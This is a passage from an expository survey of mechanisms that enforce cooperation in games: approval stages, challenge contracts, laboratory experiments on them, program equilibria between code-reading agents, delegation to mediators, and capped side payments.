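But suppose the mediator sends each player a clue, which is a random bit, before the final recommendation. If the recommendation will be 0, all players get the same bit. If it will be 1, odd-numbered players get one bit and even-numbered players get the other. A player learns nothing about the recommendation from one clue, but an odd-numbered player and an even-numbered player can work it out by comparing theirs.

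This early knowledge is harmless with a real mediator, because the colluders can't stop the final recommendation from arriving. When the players replace the mediator with their own messages, the colluders can stop sending. If they learn that the recommendation will be 0, they stop and get 1.1 under the wills instead of 1. If it will be 1, they continue and get 2. Their average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.55, so the protocol is not an exact equilibrium.

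To fix this, Abraham and colleagues first replace the mediator with one who reveals only the final action and, if necessary, a round number. The players then imitate this mediator. Colluders no longer find out early that they are about to get 1, so they compare the punishment with an expected 1.5 and keep sending messages. A harsher punishment would also work in this game. For example, if honest players chose between 0 and 1 at random, they would usually disagree and everyone would get 0.

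Wills work only if someone carries out the instructions after the conversation stalls. If the rules of the game instead assign a fixed default action to any player who hasn't chosen, honest players can't use wills to punish anyone who walks out. Then a punishment strategy lowers the required number of players only if the default actions are themselves a punishment.

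## Letting players accept or reject what the others chose

A default outcome can settle a conversation that stalls, and it can also let players reject what the others chose. In an *approval stage*, the players make their choices, see what everyone chose, and then each accept or reject the result. The choices stand if everyone accepts, but if even one player rejects them, a fixed default outcome replaces them.

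Saijo, Okano and Yamakawa (2016), in *The Approval Mechanism Experiment*, add a stage to the prisoner's dilemma in which each player accepts or rejects the other's choice. If either player rejects, the outcome defaults to mutual defection. They also call this the mate choice mechanism, because two animals form a pair only if each accepts the other. It requires only one play of the game and no trusted adviser.

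### Solving the game from the last stage

The table applies the approval stage to the running example. Each pair of payoffs lists Player 1's first.

| First-stage choices | If both accept | If anyone rejects | What the players do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Both accept | 3, 3 |
| Only Player 2 defects | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | Player 1 rejects, Player 2 accepts | 1, 1 |
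| Only Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Player 1 accepts, Player 2 rejects | 1, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Either | 1, 1 |

In the second row, Player 1 always gets 1 by rejecting, but accepting yields 0 if Player 2 also accepts and 1 otherwise. Accepting is therefore *weakly dominated*, meaning another action never does worse and sometimes does better. In the first row, rejecting is weakly dominated, because it always yields 1 while accepting yields 3 or 1.

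Suppose that nobody uses a weakly dominated action in the second stage. The players can replace each combination of first-stage choices with its result from the last column. Mutual cooperation gives them 3 each, and every other combination gives them 1 each. In this smaller game, defecting is weakly dominated too, so both players cooperate and then accept. The incentive gap and the outcome gap are both 0, and a player who defects gets 1 instead of 3.

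This method is called *backward elimination of weakly dominated strategies*, and it has to start with the last stage. Defecting is not weakly dominated at first, because a defector would get 4 from an opponent who cooperates and accepts anything. It becomes weakly dominated only after the players have ruled out such an opponent.

### When everybody rejects everything

Subgame perfection does not rule out an equilibrium in which both players always reject. A player who accepts alone changes nothing, since the other's rejection already triggers the default. Rejecting is therefore a best response after every combination of choices. Because the first-stage choices no longer affect the outcome, the players may as well defect.

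Many equilibria have this defect. Each player has 32 pure strategies (two first-stage actions, and a response to each of the four combinations of those actions), so there are 1,024 pairs of strategies. Saijo and colleagues count 416 Nash equilibria among them, of which 96 are subgame perfect. Only 16 of the 96 lead to cooperation, and the other 80 give both players the default payoff.

The bad equilibria after mutual cooperation require each player to be certain that the other will reject. If Player 1 sees a 1% chance that Player 2 will accept, accepting is worth 0.02 more than rejecting. These equilibria are still subgame perfect, because subgame perfection only requires a best response to the opponent's actual plan, and an action that ties for best qualifies. Mutual cooperation is an exact equilibrium whether or not we assume that players avoid weakly dominated actions, but an adviser who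 also wants it to be the only possible outcome must make that assumption.

Saijo and colleagues find that cooperation follows if both players are selfish, and also if one or both dislike unequal payoffs or make a point of accepting cooperation and rejecting defection. Cooperation can fail if one player cares only about the total payoff. In the running example, such a player would accept a lone defection, because 0 + 4 is more than 1 + 1. A selfish opponent who knew this would defect and get 4.

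Base games other than the prisoner's dilemma are also suitable. *Mate Choice Mechanism for Solving a Quasi-Dilemma* (Saijo and Shen, 2015) characterises the two-player games with two actions each in which backward elimination leads to cooperation. Both players must prefer mutual cooperation to the default. Whenever only one of them cooperates, at least one player must be worse off than under the default, and so have a reason to reject the outcome.

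### Who imposes the default

Players can carry out grim trigger by themselves because each controls their own future actions. An approval stage requires some way to undo a defection or to withhold the payoffs until everyone has accepted. In a shared project, for example, an organiser could collect the contributions and return them if anyone rejects the outcome. Rejecting achieves nothing if the defector already has the money and nobody can take it back.

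Enforcement need not be perfect. If a rejection in the running example takes effect only with probability e, and the defection otherwise stands, a cooperator still prefers to reject. The defector's expected payoff is 4(1 − e) + e = 4 − 3e, so the incentive gap is 1 − 3e when e is below 1/3 and 0 otherwise. This is the same formula as for grim trigger, with e in place of the discount factor.

Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2018), in *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, add two requirements. The players must agree beforehand to use the approval stage, and they must agree on what counts as cooperation. To show that the second can be hard to meet, they cite climate policy, where countries negotiated for more than 20 years without settling exactly what each should do.

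Sometimes the players can impose the default without outside help. The 2016 paper interprets nuclear deterrence as an approval stage. A superpower that detects an attack has time to strike back and make the attack mutual. The comparison assumes that the victim would rather strike back, just as a cooperator in the running example prefers 1 to 0.

### Approval and compensation in the laboratory

The *compensation mechanism*, which Hal Varian proposed in 1994, puts the extra stage before the dilemma. Each player offers the other a payment for cooperating. In the running example, a player always gains 1 by defecting, so an offer of 1 exactly offsets this gain. The offer is worth making because the other's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 3. Both players offering 1 and cooperating is a subgame-perfect outcome, and it is the only one if offers can take any value.

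However, a player offered exactly 1 gets the same payoff from both actions. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the player breaks this tie by cooperating, because the other player would otherwise prefer to offer slightly more. Backward elimination removes neither action, because neither is weakly dominated. The compensation mechanism therefore guarantees cooperation under subgame perfection but not under backward elimination, while the approval stage guarantees it under backward elimination but not under subgame perfection.

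Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa used this contrast to test which kind of reasoning people follow. At Osaka University, 60 people played a prisoner's dilemma with an approval stage, another 60 played it with the compensation mechanism, and 20 played it with neither. Each person played 19 rounds and never met the same partner twice, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Players got 14 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 17 and the cooperator got 7.

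Without an added stage, people cooperated 7.9% of the time, and in none of the 190 pairs did both players cooperate. The compensation mechanism raised average cooperation to 75.2%, and the approval stage raised it to 93.2%, counting only cooperation that both players accepted. In the first round, cooperation was already 63.3% under compensation and 90% under approval. Cooperation under compensation rose with experience, from 64.3% in the first five rounds to 82% in the last five.

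The ties seem to have affected whether players cooperated. In this game, an offer of 3 exactly cancels the gain from defecting, and offers had to be in whole units, so theory predicts offers of 3 or 4. In 83 pairs, one player was offered 3 and defected, while the other was offered 4 and cooperated. In 58 pairs with the same offers, both cooperated. Even when the incentive gap is 0, a player may lose nothing by deviating.

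Saijo and colleagues also point out that the approval stage is easier to think through than the compensation mechanism, which allows many combinations of offers, each creating a different game. In the approval stage, a player has to consider only four possible second stages and compare two numbers in each.

Neither repetition nor wording explains the result. In a single-round session, all 20 people cooperated and accepted, compared with 2 of 20 who cooperated without the approval stage. When the experimenters described the second stage as a unanimous vote on the outcome, cooperation averaged 95.8%.

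Saijo and Shen tried unequal payoffs, chosen so that the compensation mechanism could not guarantee cooperation even in theory. With an approval stage, people chose to cooperate 76.7% of the time in the first round and 96.7% over all 19 rounds. Both players in a pair cooperated 56.7% of the time in the first round and 93.5% overall, so inequality delayed mutual cooperation but did not prevent it. All these sessions took place at one university and involved two players with two actions each. In an older experiment by Banks, Plott and Porter, groups voted on contributions to a shared project, and requiring unanimity made the results less efficient.

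### When players can cooperate by degrees

The threat of rejection deters a player from departing from the suggested strategy only if someone would want to reject. This is a problem when players can make small deviations. In *The Minimum Approval Mechanism Implements the Efficient Public Good Allocation*, Masuda, Okano and Saijo (2013) study two players who each have 10 and may contribute any part of it to a common project. Each player keeps the rest and receives 0.7 times the total contributions, so each gets 14 if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes.

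Suppose the suggestion is to contribute everything, and a rejection cancels all contributions. If Player 2 contributes only 8, Player 1 gets 12.6 and Player 2 gets 14.6. Player 1 accepts because 12.6 is still better than the default of 10. Player 2 can reduce the contribution to about 4.3 before Player 1 becomes indifferent, which raises Player 2's payoff to about 15.7. Without an approval stage, Player 2 could contribute nothing and get 17. The approval stage therefore reduces the incentive gap from 3 to 1.7.

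If Player 1 expects to be undercut, they will contribute less too. The best reply to a full contribution is to contribute about 43% of one's money, the best reply to that is about 18%, and so on downwards.

Masuda and colleagues solve this with their *minimum approval mechanism*, under which a rejection reduces the larger contribution to the level of the smaller one. If Player 1 contributes 10 and Player 2 contributes 8, Player 1 now prefers to reject, because contributions of 8 each give both players 13.2. Player 2 would have received 14 by contributing everything, so each unit held back lowers Player 2's payoff by 0.4, however small the deviation. After backward elimination, each player's only remaining choice is to contribute everything, and both gaps are 0.

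The default must depend on the players' choices, but it never forces anyone to contribute more than they offered. The average of the two contributions would also work as a default, but the player who offered less would then have to contribute more than they offered. Masuda and colleagues prove that theirs is the only approval rule that leads to full contributions under backward elimination and meets three conditions: choices that everyone accepts stand, nobody has to contribute more than they chose, and raising the initial choices never lowers the final contributions.

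Subgame perfection again allows much worse outcomes. Any equal contributions, including zero, can be an equilibrium. If Player 2 contributes nothing, Player 1 cannot gain by offering more, because Player 1 would then want to reject the result and take the offer back.

In the experiment, also at Osaka University, each player had 24 tokens and met 19 different partners. Contributions averaged 10.2% without an approval stage and 28.4% with the simple version, in which a rejection cancelled everything. Under the minimum rule they averaged 94.9%, rising from 76.9% in the first round to 97.8% in the fifth before ending at 89.7%. Both players contributed everything in 475 of 570 pairs under the minimum rule, but in only seven pairs under the simple version. The simple version's average falls between the first and second steps of the undercutting described above.

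### Challenging a report

An approval stage assumes that whoever imposes the default can see the players' choices. But in many contracts, both parties know something that no court can check. Suppose a seller has made a good worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer. Both parties know which, and the suggestion is that the buyer pay what the good is worth. If the contract relied on the buyer's report, a buyer with a good worth 14 could report 10 and gain 4.

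Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show how the seller can keep the buyer honest. One party makes a report, the other agrees or challenges, and after a challenge the first party faces a choice that reveals the truth. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the idea with the following contract, which they take from Hart and Moore:

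1. The buyer reports "high" and pays 14, or reports "low".
2. After "low", the seller can agree, in which case the buyer pays 10, or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer takes this offer, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

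The table shows the payoffs from each decision. The first two rows leave out the buyer's fine, which the buyer has already paid by then. The seller's payoffs after a refusal are based on the seller valuing the good as much as the buyer does.

| | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes the offer at 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Buyer refuses and tosses the coin | 7 | 5 |
| Seller challenges a "low" report | 15 | −4 |
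| Seller agrees to a "low" report | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer reports "low" | −1 | 0 |
| Buyer reports "high" | 0 | −4 |

If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer prefers to take the offer, so the seller gains by challenging a false report and the buyer does better by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer would refuse the offer, so the seller doesn't challenge an honest report. The incentive gap and the outcome gap are both 0, nobody pays a fine, and the third party never needs to know what the good is worth.

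Subgame perfection excludes the bad outcome here. A dishonest buyer could deter a challenge if the seller believed the buyer would then refuse the offer, but this threat is not credible because the buyer gets 7 by refusing and 8 by accepting. Moore and Repullo prove that similar mechanisms with at most three stages can achieve almost any rule for choosing outcomes, provided there is something like money to reward and fine the players with. This holds for three or more players, and under reasonable conditions for two.

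### A slight doubt about the facts

The contract requires each party to be certain of the value and certain that the other is too. Aghion and colleagues replace this certainty with signals that are almost always correct. Suppose the two possible values are equally likely, and the seller misjudges the value one time in 100 and the buyer one time in 10,000.

Now suppose the buyer always reports honestly. A seller who believes the good is worth 14 but hears "low" must conclude that one of them is mistaken. The mistake is far more likely to be the seller's, and the probability that the good is worth only 10 is about 99.5%. So the seller doesn't challenge. A buyer who believes the good is worth 14 can then safely report "low" and save 4, so honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in which the players randomise comes close to honest reporting either,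 however rare the mistakes are.

Their result concerns exact equilibria. If the seller ignores the buyer's report and always acts on their own signal, the buyer still does best to be honest. The seller then challenges an honest "low" report only when the two signals disagree, which happens in about one of every 200 sales, and loses about 14 compared with agreeing. The incentive gap is only about 0.07 when measured before the signals arrive, but almost 14 when measured as the seller hears the report, so Mailath and colleagues' objection to averaging the gain over a long game applies here too.

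Slight doubt can also create a bad equilibrium. Suppose that when the signals disagree, the low one is usually right. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer could attribute it to a mistake by a seller with a low signal, conclude that the good was probably worth 10, and refuse the offer. The seller expects this refusal and doesn't challenge. The buyer's threat to refuse, which was empty under certainty, is now believable, so a seller whose good is worth 14 receives 10, however small the doubt.

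Aghion and colleagues prove that no other sequence of stages avoids the problem for a rule that lacks *Maskin monotonicity*, at least when there are finitely many possible facts and strategies. Any mechanism that works for such a rule under certainty has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt. Maskin monotonicity requires an outcome that is right in one situation to remain right in any other where nobody ranks it lower against the alternatives. The rule here lacks this property. A sale at 10 is the right outcome when the good is worth 10, and it doesn't become less attractive to either party when the good is worth 14, so the property would require the price to stay at 10.

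### Retaliating against a justified challenge

People have trouble with challenge stages even when everyone knows the facts. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory and found that buyers did not tell the truth in a substantial number of cases, although both parties knew the value. An earlier draft, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2014), attributes this to participants doubting that their partner was rational.

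*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) identifies a different cause. In the experiment, a seller could make a costly effort to raise the value of a good. The buyer then reported the value, and the seller could challenge the report. A challenged buyer paid a fine and received a new offer that only a dishonest buyer should accept. For example, a buyer who reported 100 for a good worth 200 might be offered it at 105. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid a fine and no trade took place.

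Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged them. Sellers had good reason not to, because buyers refused about 80% of the new offers that followed a challenge, even though they would have earned more by accepting. After a refusal, both sides paid large fines. When pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, most opted out.

Random mistakes don't explain this pattern, since they would also have led buyers to accept offers they should have refused. Fehr and colleagues conclude that buyers were retaliating. Two weeks earlier, they had used a questionnaire to measure how inclined participants were to return unkindness, and buyers who scored high were more likely to tell small lies. Such buyers knew they would refuse an offer after a challenge and probably expected sellers to anticipate this.

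In the Hart–Moore contract, a buyer can retaliate against a challenge at little cost. A challenged buyer whose good is worth 14 has already paid the fine, and refusing the offer costs only 1 more but lowers the seller's payoff from 15 to −2. If the seller expects a refusal with probability r, the expected payoff from a challenge is 15 − 17r, which is more than the 10 from agreeing only if r is below about 0.29. At the refusal rate in the experiment, it would be 1.4.

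In an approval stage, the wish to retaliate supports the suggested joint strategy, because a cooperator who rejects a defection both hurts the defector and gains by it. In the Osaka sessions with the standard wording, cooperators rejected 32 of the 33 lone defections. After a justified challenge, by contrast, the person who lied is the one with a grievance, and retaliating destroys the seller's incentive to challenge.

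Changing the size of the payments did little to help. Fehr and colleagues gave buyers a stronger reason to be honest by lowering the price after an unchallenged report. Small lies became less common, but buyers still refused many offers, and some overstated the value because they feared sellers would challenge a true report. Only 35% of pairs kept the mechanism. With a smaller fine, buyers still refused 65% of offers after small lies, 34.5% of reports were true, and 36% of pairs kept the mechanism.

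The final version of the study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), includes the desire to retaliate in the players' payoffs and uses the resulting theory to develop a new mechanism. This mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency, so the earlier failures don't rule out challenge stages altogether. They do show that a threat that is credible to players who care only about money can fail with people who are willing to lose some money to retaliate.

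## Conditional commitments in games played once

A buyer who refuses an offer out of spite and a punisher who would rather forgive both cause trouble because they choose their response after the deviation. Players can avoid this by committing to a response beforehand, as the divorcing couple in the first section could by hiring flexible lawyers. The commitment already fixes the response, so this works without a later round and nobody has to be willing to punish.

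### Seeing only part of the opponent's rule

Each player's commitment is a rule that depends on the opponent's rule, which may itself depend on the player's own, so it isn't obvious that such a game is well defined. In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier suggested that people could choose between two publicly visible dispositions. Constrained maximisers cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, while straightforward maximisers always defect. Wärneryd questions the omission of all other dispositions. With two visible dispositions, there are four ways to respond to them. If players can see all four, there are 16 ways to respond to those, and if they can see all 16, there are 65,536. Each larger set allows more responses than it contains, which is why, as the first section showed, no set of strategies can contain every possible response to its own members.

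Wärneryd fixes this by letting players respond however they like, but showing them only which *class* the opponent's rule belongs to. With two classes, a rule specifies one action for each class, so there are four rules. CD means cooperating with opponents in class 1 and defecting against those in class 2. Suppose class 1 contains only CD, and class 2 contains CC, DC and DD. If both players choose CD, they cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switches to another rule moves into class 2, so the opponent defects and the player gets at most 1. Both the incentive gap and the outcome gap are 0.

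It is enough for players to see how the opponent would treat a cooperator; they don't need to recognise exact copies of their own rule. Suppose class 1 contains both CD and CC. If both players choose CD, a player who switches to CC still gets 3, and a player who switches to DC or DD gets 1.

Classes can also replace a shared lottery. Take the game from the first section in which two players want to choose different actions, and one then gets 2 and the other 1. Suppose the target is that Player 2 gets the 2 with probability 2/3. Wärneryd gives each player three designated rules, each alone in its class, and puts all other rules in a fourth class. He chooses the designated rules so that they lead to these payoffs:

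| | Player 2 picks X | Player 2 picks Y | Player 2 picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 picks C** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each player picks one of their three designated rules with equal probability. Every row and every column contains the same payoffs equally often, so neither player can change the odds of each payoff by favouring one rule. Player 1 averages 1⅓ and Player 2 averages 1⅔. If a player deviates to a rule from the fourth class, one of the opponent's designated rules takes one action and the other two take the other action. The deviator therefore faces the two actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the mix that holds a player to the minmax value of 2/3.

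For a general two-player game, Wärneryd approximates the target probabilities and the punishment lottery by fractions with a common denominator m. Each player then has m designated rules, and each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. If the target gives both players strictly more than their minmax values, the rounded punishment still deters deviation when m is large enough, so the equilibrium is exact. The only remaining error is the gap between the resulting outcome and the target, which shrinks to 0 as m grows. An earlier version of the paper, Wärneryd (2009), *Observable Strategies*, points out that this gap hardly matters in practice, because no real randomising device can produce irrational probabilities.

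The earlier version also gives reasons to doubt that people could observe one another's rules, even coarsely. Players asked to report their own class would have a reason to lie. A visible trait such as a green beard wouldn't stay a reliable sign of conditional cooperation either, because green-bearded defectors would do better than green-bearded cooperators. The construction is more plausible for contracts and for instructions to delegates, which players can make public and binding.

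### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs are another way to make rules visible. In a *program game*, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A player can write the rule that caused the contradiction, "do the opposite of what the opponent's rule does against itself", as a program. But when this program plays against a copy of itself, it has to work out its own action before it can choose the opposite, so it never finishes. A program game therefore needs a way to handle programs that run for ever, such as excluding them or counting them as defecting.

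In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. His program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are individually rational and that the players can produce by randomising independently. The equilibria are exact and deliver the promised payoffs, so both gaps are 0. In the game where the players want to choose different actions, a shared coin toss would give each of them 1.5, but independent randomising can give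 them equal payoffs of at most 0.75. To get higher equal payoffs, the players need a shared source of randomness or a random choice among several programs, like the choice of rules in the table above.

Comparing code works only if the players submit exactly the same text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan, Oesterheld describes one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs mean the same thing, but they defect against each other. A single extra space in one program has the same effect.

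A more robust program searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains why, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if we can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", we can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of P, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This argument proves the theorem's condition, so a proof of P exists, and the programs find it and cooperate.

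No program can search through all possible proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that searching up to some large enough length works, even if the two programs use different limits. If the programs instead search for a proof that the opponent will defect, and defect if they find one, the same reasoning leads both to defect. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output.

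### A program that simulates its opponent

A program could avoid proofs by running the opponent's program and copying its action. But if both players submit such a program, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

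Suppose both players submit this program. Each run stops at once with probability ε or starts one more simulation. The probability that a chain contains at least n simulations is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The expected number of simulations in a chain is

(1 − ε)/ε,

or roughly 1/ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, it is 99, and the chance of needing 1,000 or more is below 1 in 20,000. The last simulated program in the chain cooperates outright, the program that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate.

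To see how small ε must be in the running example, suppose Player 2 submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p against Player 1's program. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. A player's expected payoff is 1, plus 3 times the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player does. Player 2 therefore gets

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

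If ε is at most 2/3, the coefficient of p is not negative, so Player 2 can do no better than always cooperate and get 3. If ε is above 2/3, Player 2 does best by always defecting, which yields 3ε − 2 more than cooperating would.

| ε | Expected simulations | Payoff from always defecting | Incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
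| 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The condition ε ≤ 2/3 is the same as 1 − ε ≥ 1/3, so 1 − ε plays the same role as the discount factor did for grim trigger. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. The chain of simulations is like a repeated game in which each round leads to another with probability 1 − ε.

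The program responds to what the opponent does, so small differences in how the opponent's code is written don't matter. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that the program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs, and that these mixed pairs are equilibria too. To avoid cooperating with opponents that cooperate even with defectors, one type of proof-searching program first checks that the opponent would usually defect against a program that always defects. The simulating program does so only with probability 1 − ε, so for this pair the check must not require a higher probability.

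The method is hard to extend to three players. If each program simulated both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation would start 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Simulating one opponent at random would limit the number, but might not show whom to punish. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, Players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to each of the three players or take 8 for themselves, and Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If Player 1's program simulates Player 2 and Player 2 defects, Player 2 may only have been responding to a defection by Player 3 in a deeper simulation.

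Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine its round in an imaginary repeated game. In the first round, a program acts immediately. In any later round, it simulates all the players in every earlier round and responds to the whole history. The simulations end because they always move to earlier rounds. These programs can support any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax values.

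Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve everything in Tennenholtz's theorem. The programs of Cooper and colleagues can still do well if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Payoffs in the three-player example have this form, and the programs can make full cooperation an equilibrium there.

### Commitments that bind only together

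Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, who used the divorce example, proved that suitable conditional commitments can support every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs in any two-player game. The commitments are voluntary, because each player may decline to commit and play the base game.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) points out that unconditional commitments can't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who promises to cooperate whatever happens only lets the opponent get a payoff of 4 by defecting. Conditional commitments work, but they require players to reveal their commitment strategies or their programs' code, which may be impractical.

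Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which nobody has to read anyone's rule. Each player proposes an action for themselves, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds all the players if everyone commits; otherwise they all choose freely. In the running example, suppose both players propose to cooperate, commit only if both proposed this, and defect whenever the plan fails. A player who instead proposes to defect, or who declines to commit, gets 1 instead of 3, so both gaps are 0.

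This resembles the approval stage, but players decide before they act, so nobody needs to undo a defection. Somebody must still hold the players to a plan once they have all committed.

### Mediators that play for the players

A mediator can provide that enforcement by choosing actions on the players' behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied such mediators. As *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement, each player either delegates to the mediator or chooses their own action. The mediator sees who has delegated and acts for those players according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.

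In the running example, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone:

| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is always better than cooperating personally and at least as good as defecting. It is better than defecting if the opponent delegates. Both players delegating is therefore an exact equilibrium, and it is the only outcome if neither player uses a weakly dominated action. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone still gets a payoff of 1.

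A mediator who only advises the players can't get them to cooperate, because nobody would follow the advice. A mediator who plays for them can, but they would need to trust the mediator much more or have some way to verify that the plan is binding.

The same idea works in any game where some combination of actions gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium does. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays the better combination. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium actions for the players who delegated. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium even if the players first have to propose a mediator and vote on it.

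### Side payments in small steps

Under the compensation mechanism in the previous section, players could pay one another only for cooperating. If players may promise any payment for any outcome, they can use the promises to exploit each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this problem, which Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie identified in 2005, with a version of Chicken:

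| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The players' total payoff is highest when Player 1 swerves and Player 2 goes straight, which is already an equilibrium. But Player 1 can promise Player 2 a payment of 20 if exactly this happens. Player 1 would then get −19 by swerving when Player 2 goes straight, so Player 1 is certain to go straight and Player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 never has to make the payment, because the players never reach the outcome that triggers it. The promise raises Player 1's payoff from 1 to 2, lowers Player 2's from 2 to 0, and reduces the total from 3 to 2.

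Geffner and colleagues prevent such moves by limiting the size of promises. In each round, every player can promise only a small amount for each outcome, and the promises are public and binding. The players then vote on whether to continue. If even one votes to stop, they play the base game with the payments promised so far. Their example uses this game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
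|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play A. Suppose they would rather both play B, with Player 1 paying 6 so that the payoffs become 4 and 3. Each round's promise is capped at 1, so in each of six rounds Player 1 promises to pay 1 more if both play B. The payoffs from both playing B change from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, then 8 and −1, and so on. After the sixth round, the players stop and play B. If anyone deviates from this schedule, they stop at once and both play A, which gives each a payoff of 0.

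Player 1 might like to stop after one round, when mutual B is already an equilibrium and would give Player 1 a payoff of 9. But Player 2 would respond to an early stop by playing A, and Player 1 could then do no better than play A too. The cap keeps this threat credible, because B yields 2 less than A against an opponent who plays A, and one player's promises in a single round are too small to reverse this. The schedule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium with both gaps equal to 0.

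Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in every finite game that has a *non-degenerate* Nash equilibrium (roughly, one that survives any small change in the payoffs). For some positive cap, the players can reach the highest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does. The number of rounds in their construction is inversely proportional to the cap.

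The condition excludes games in which one small promise can destroy the equilibrium that serves as the threat. In one example, both players get 5 in equilibrium but are indifferent to switching actions. Player 1 can break this tie with tiny promises and then make no more, which leaves a single equilibrium with payoffs of about 9 for Player 1 and 2 for Player 2. No threat can prevent this, because Player 1 could get at most 9 from the outcome with the highest total payoff.

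Players who can't pay each other may still be able to promise to destroy some of their own payoff. In the running example, the players could make promises over four rounds, each time adding 0.25 to the amount they would give up if they defected alone. This lowers a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 3, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If either player departs from the schedule, both stop making promises and defect. Neither player defects alone, so neither gives up any payoff. Geffner and colleagues prove that players can use this method to reach any single outcome that everyone strictly prefers to some non-degenerate equilibrium.

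### Paying to predict the other player

In program games, both programs can read each other's code at no cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can predict the other and has to pay to do so. In its example, a saver with $100,000 considers hiring a company's AI assistant. If the AI cooperates, the saver and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000 and the saver loses the $100,000. Without simulation, the saver expects the AI to defect and doesn't hire it, so both get 0.

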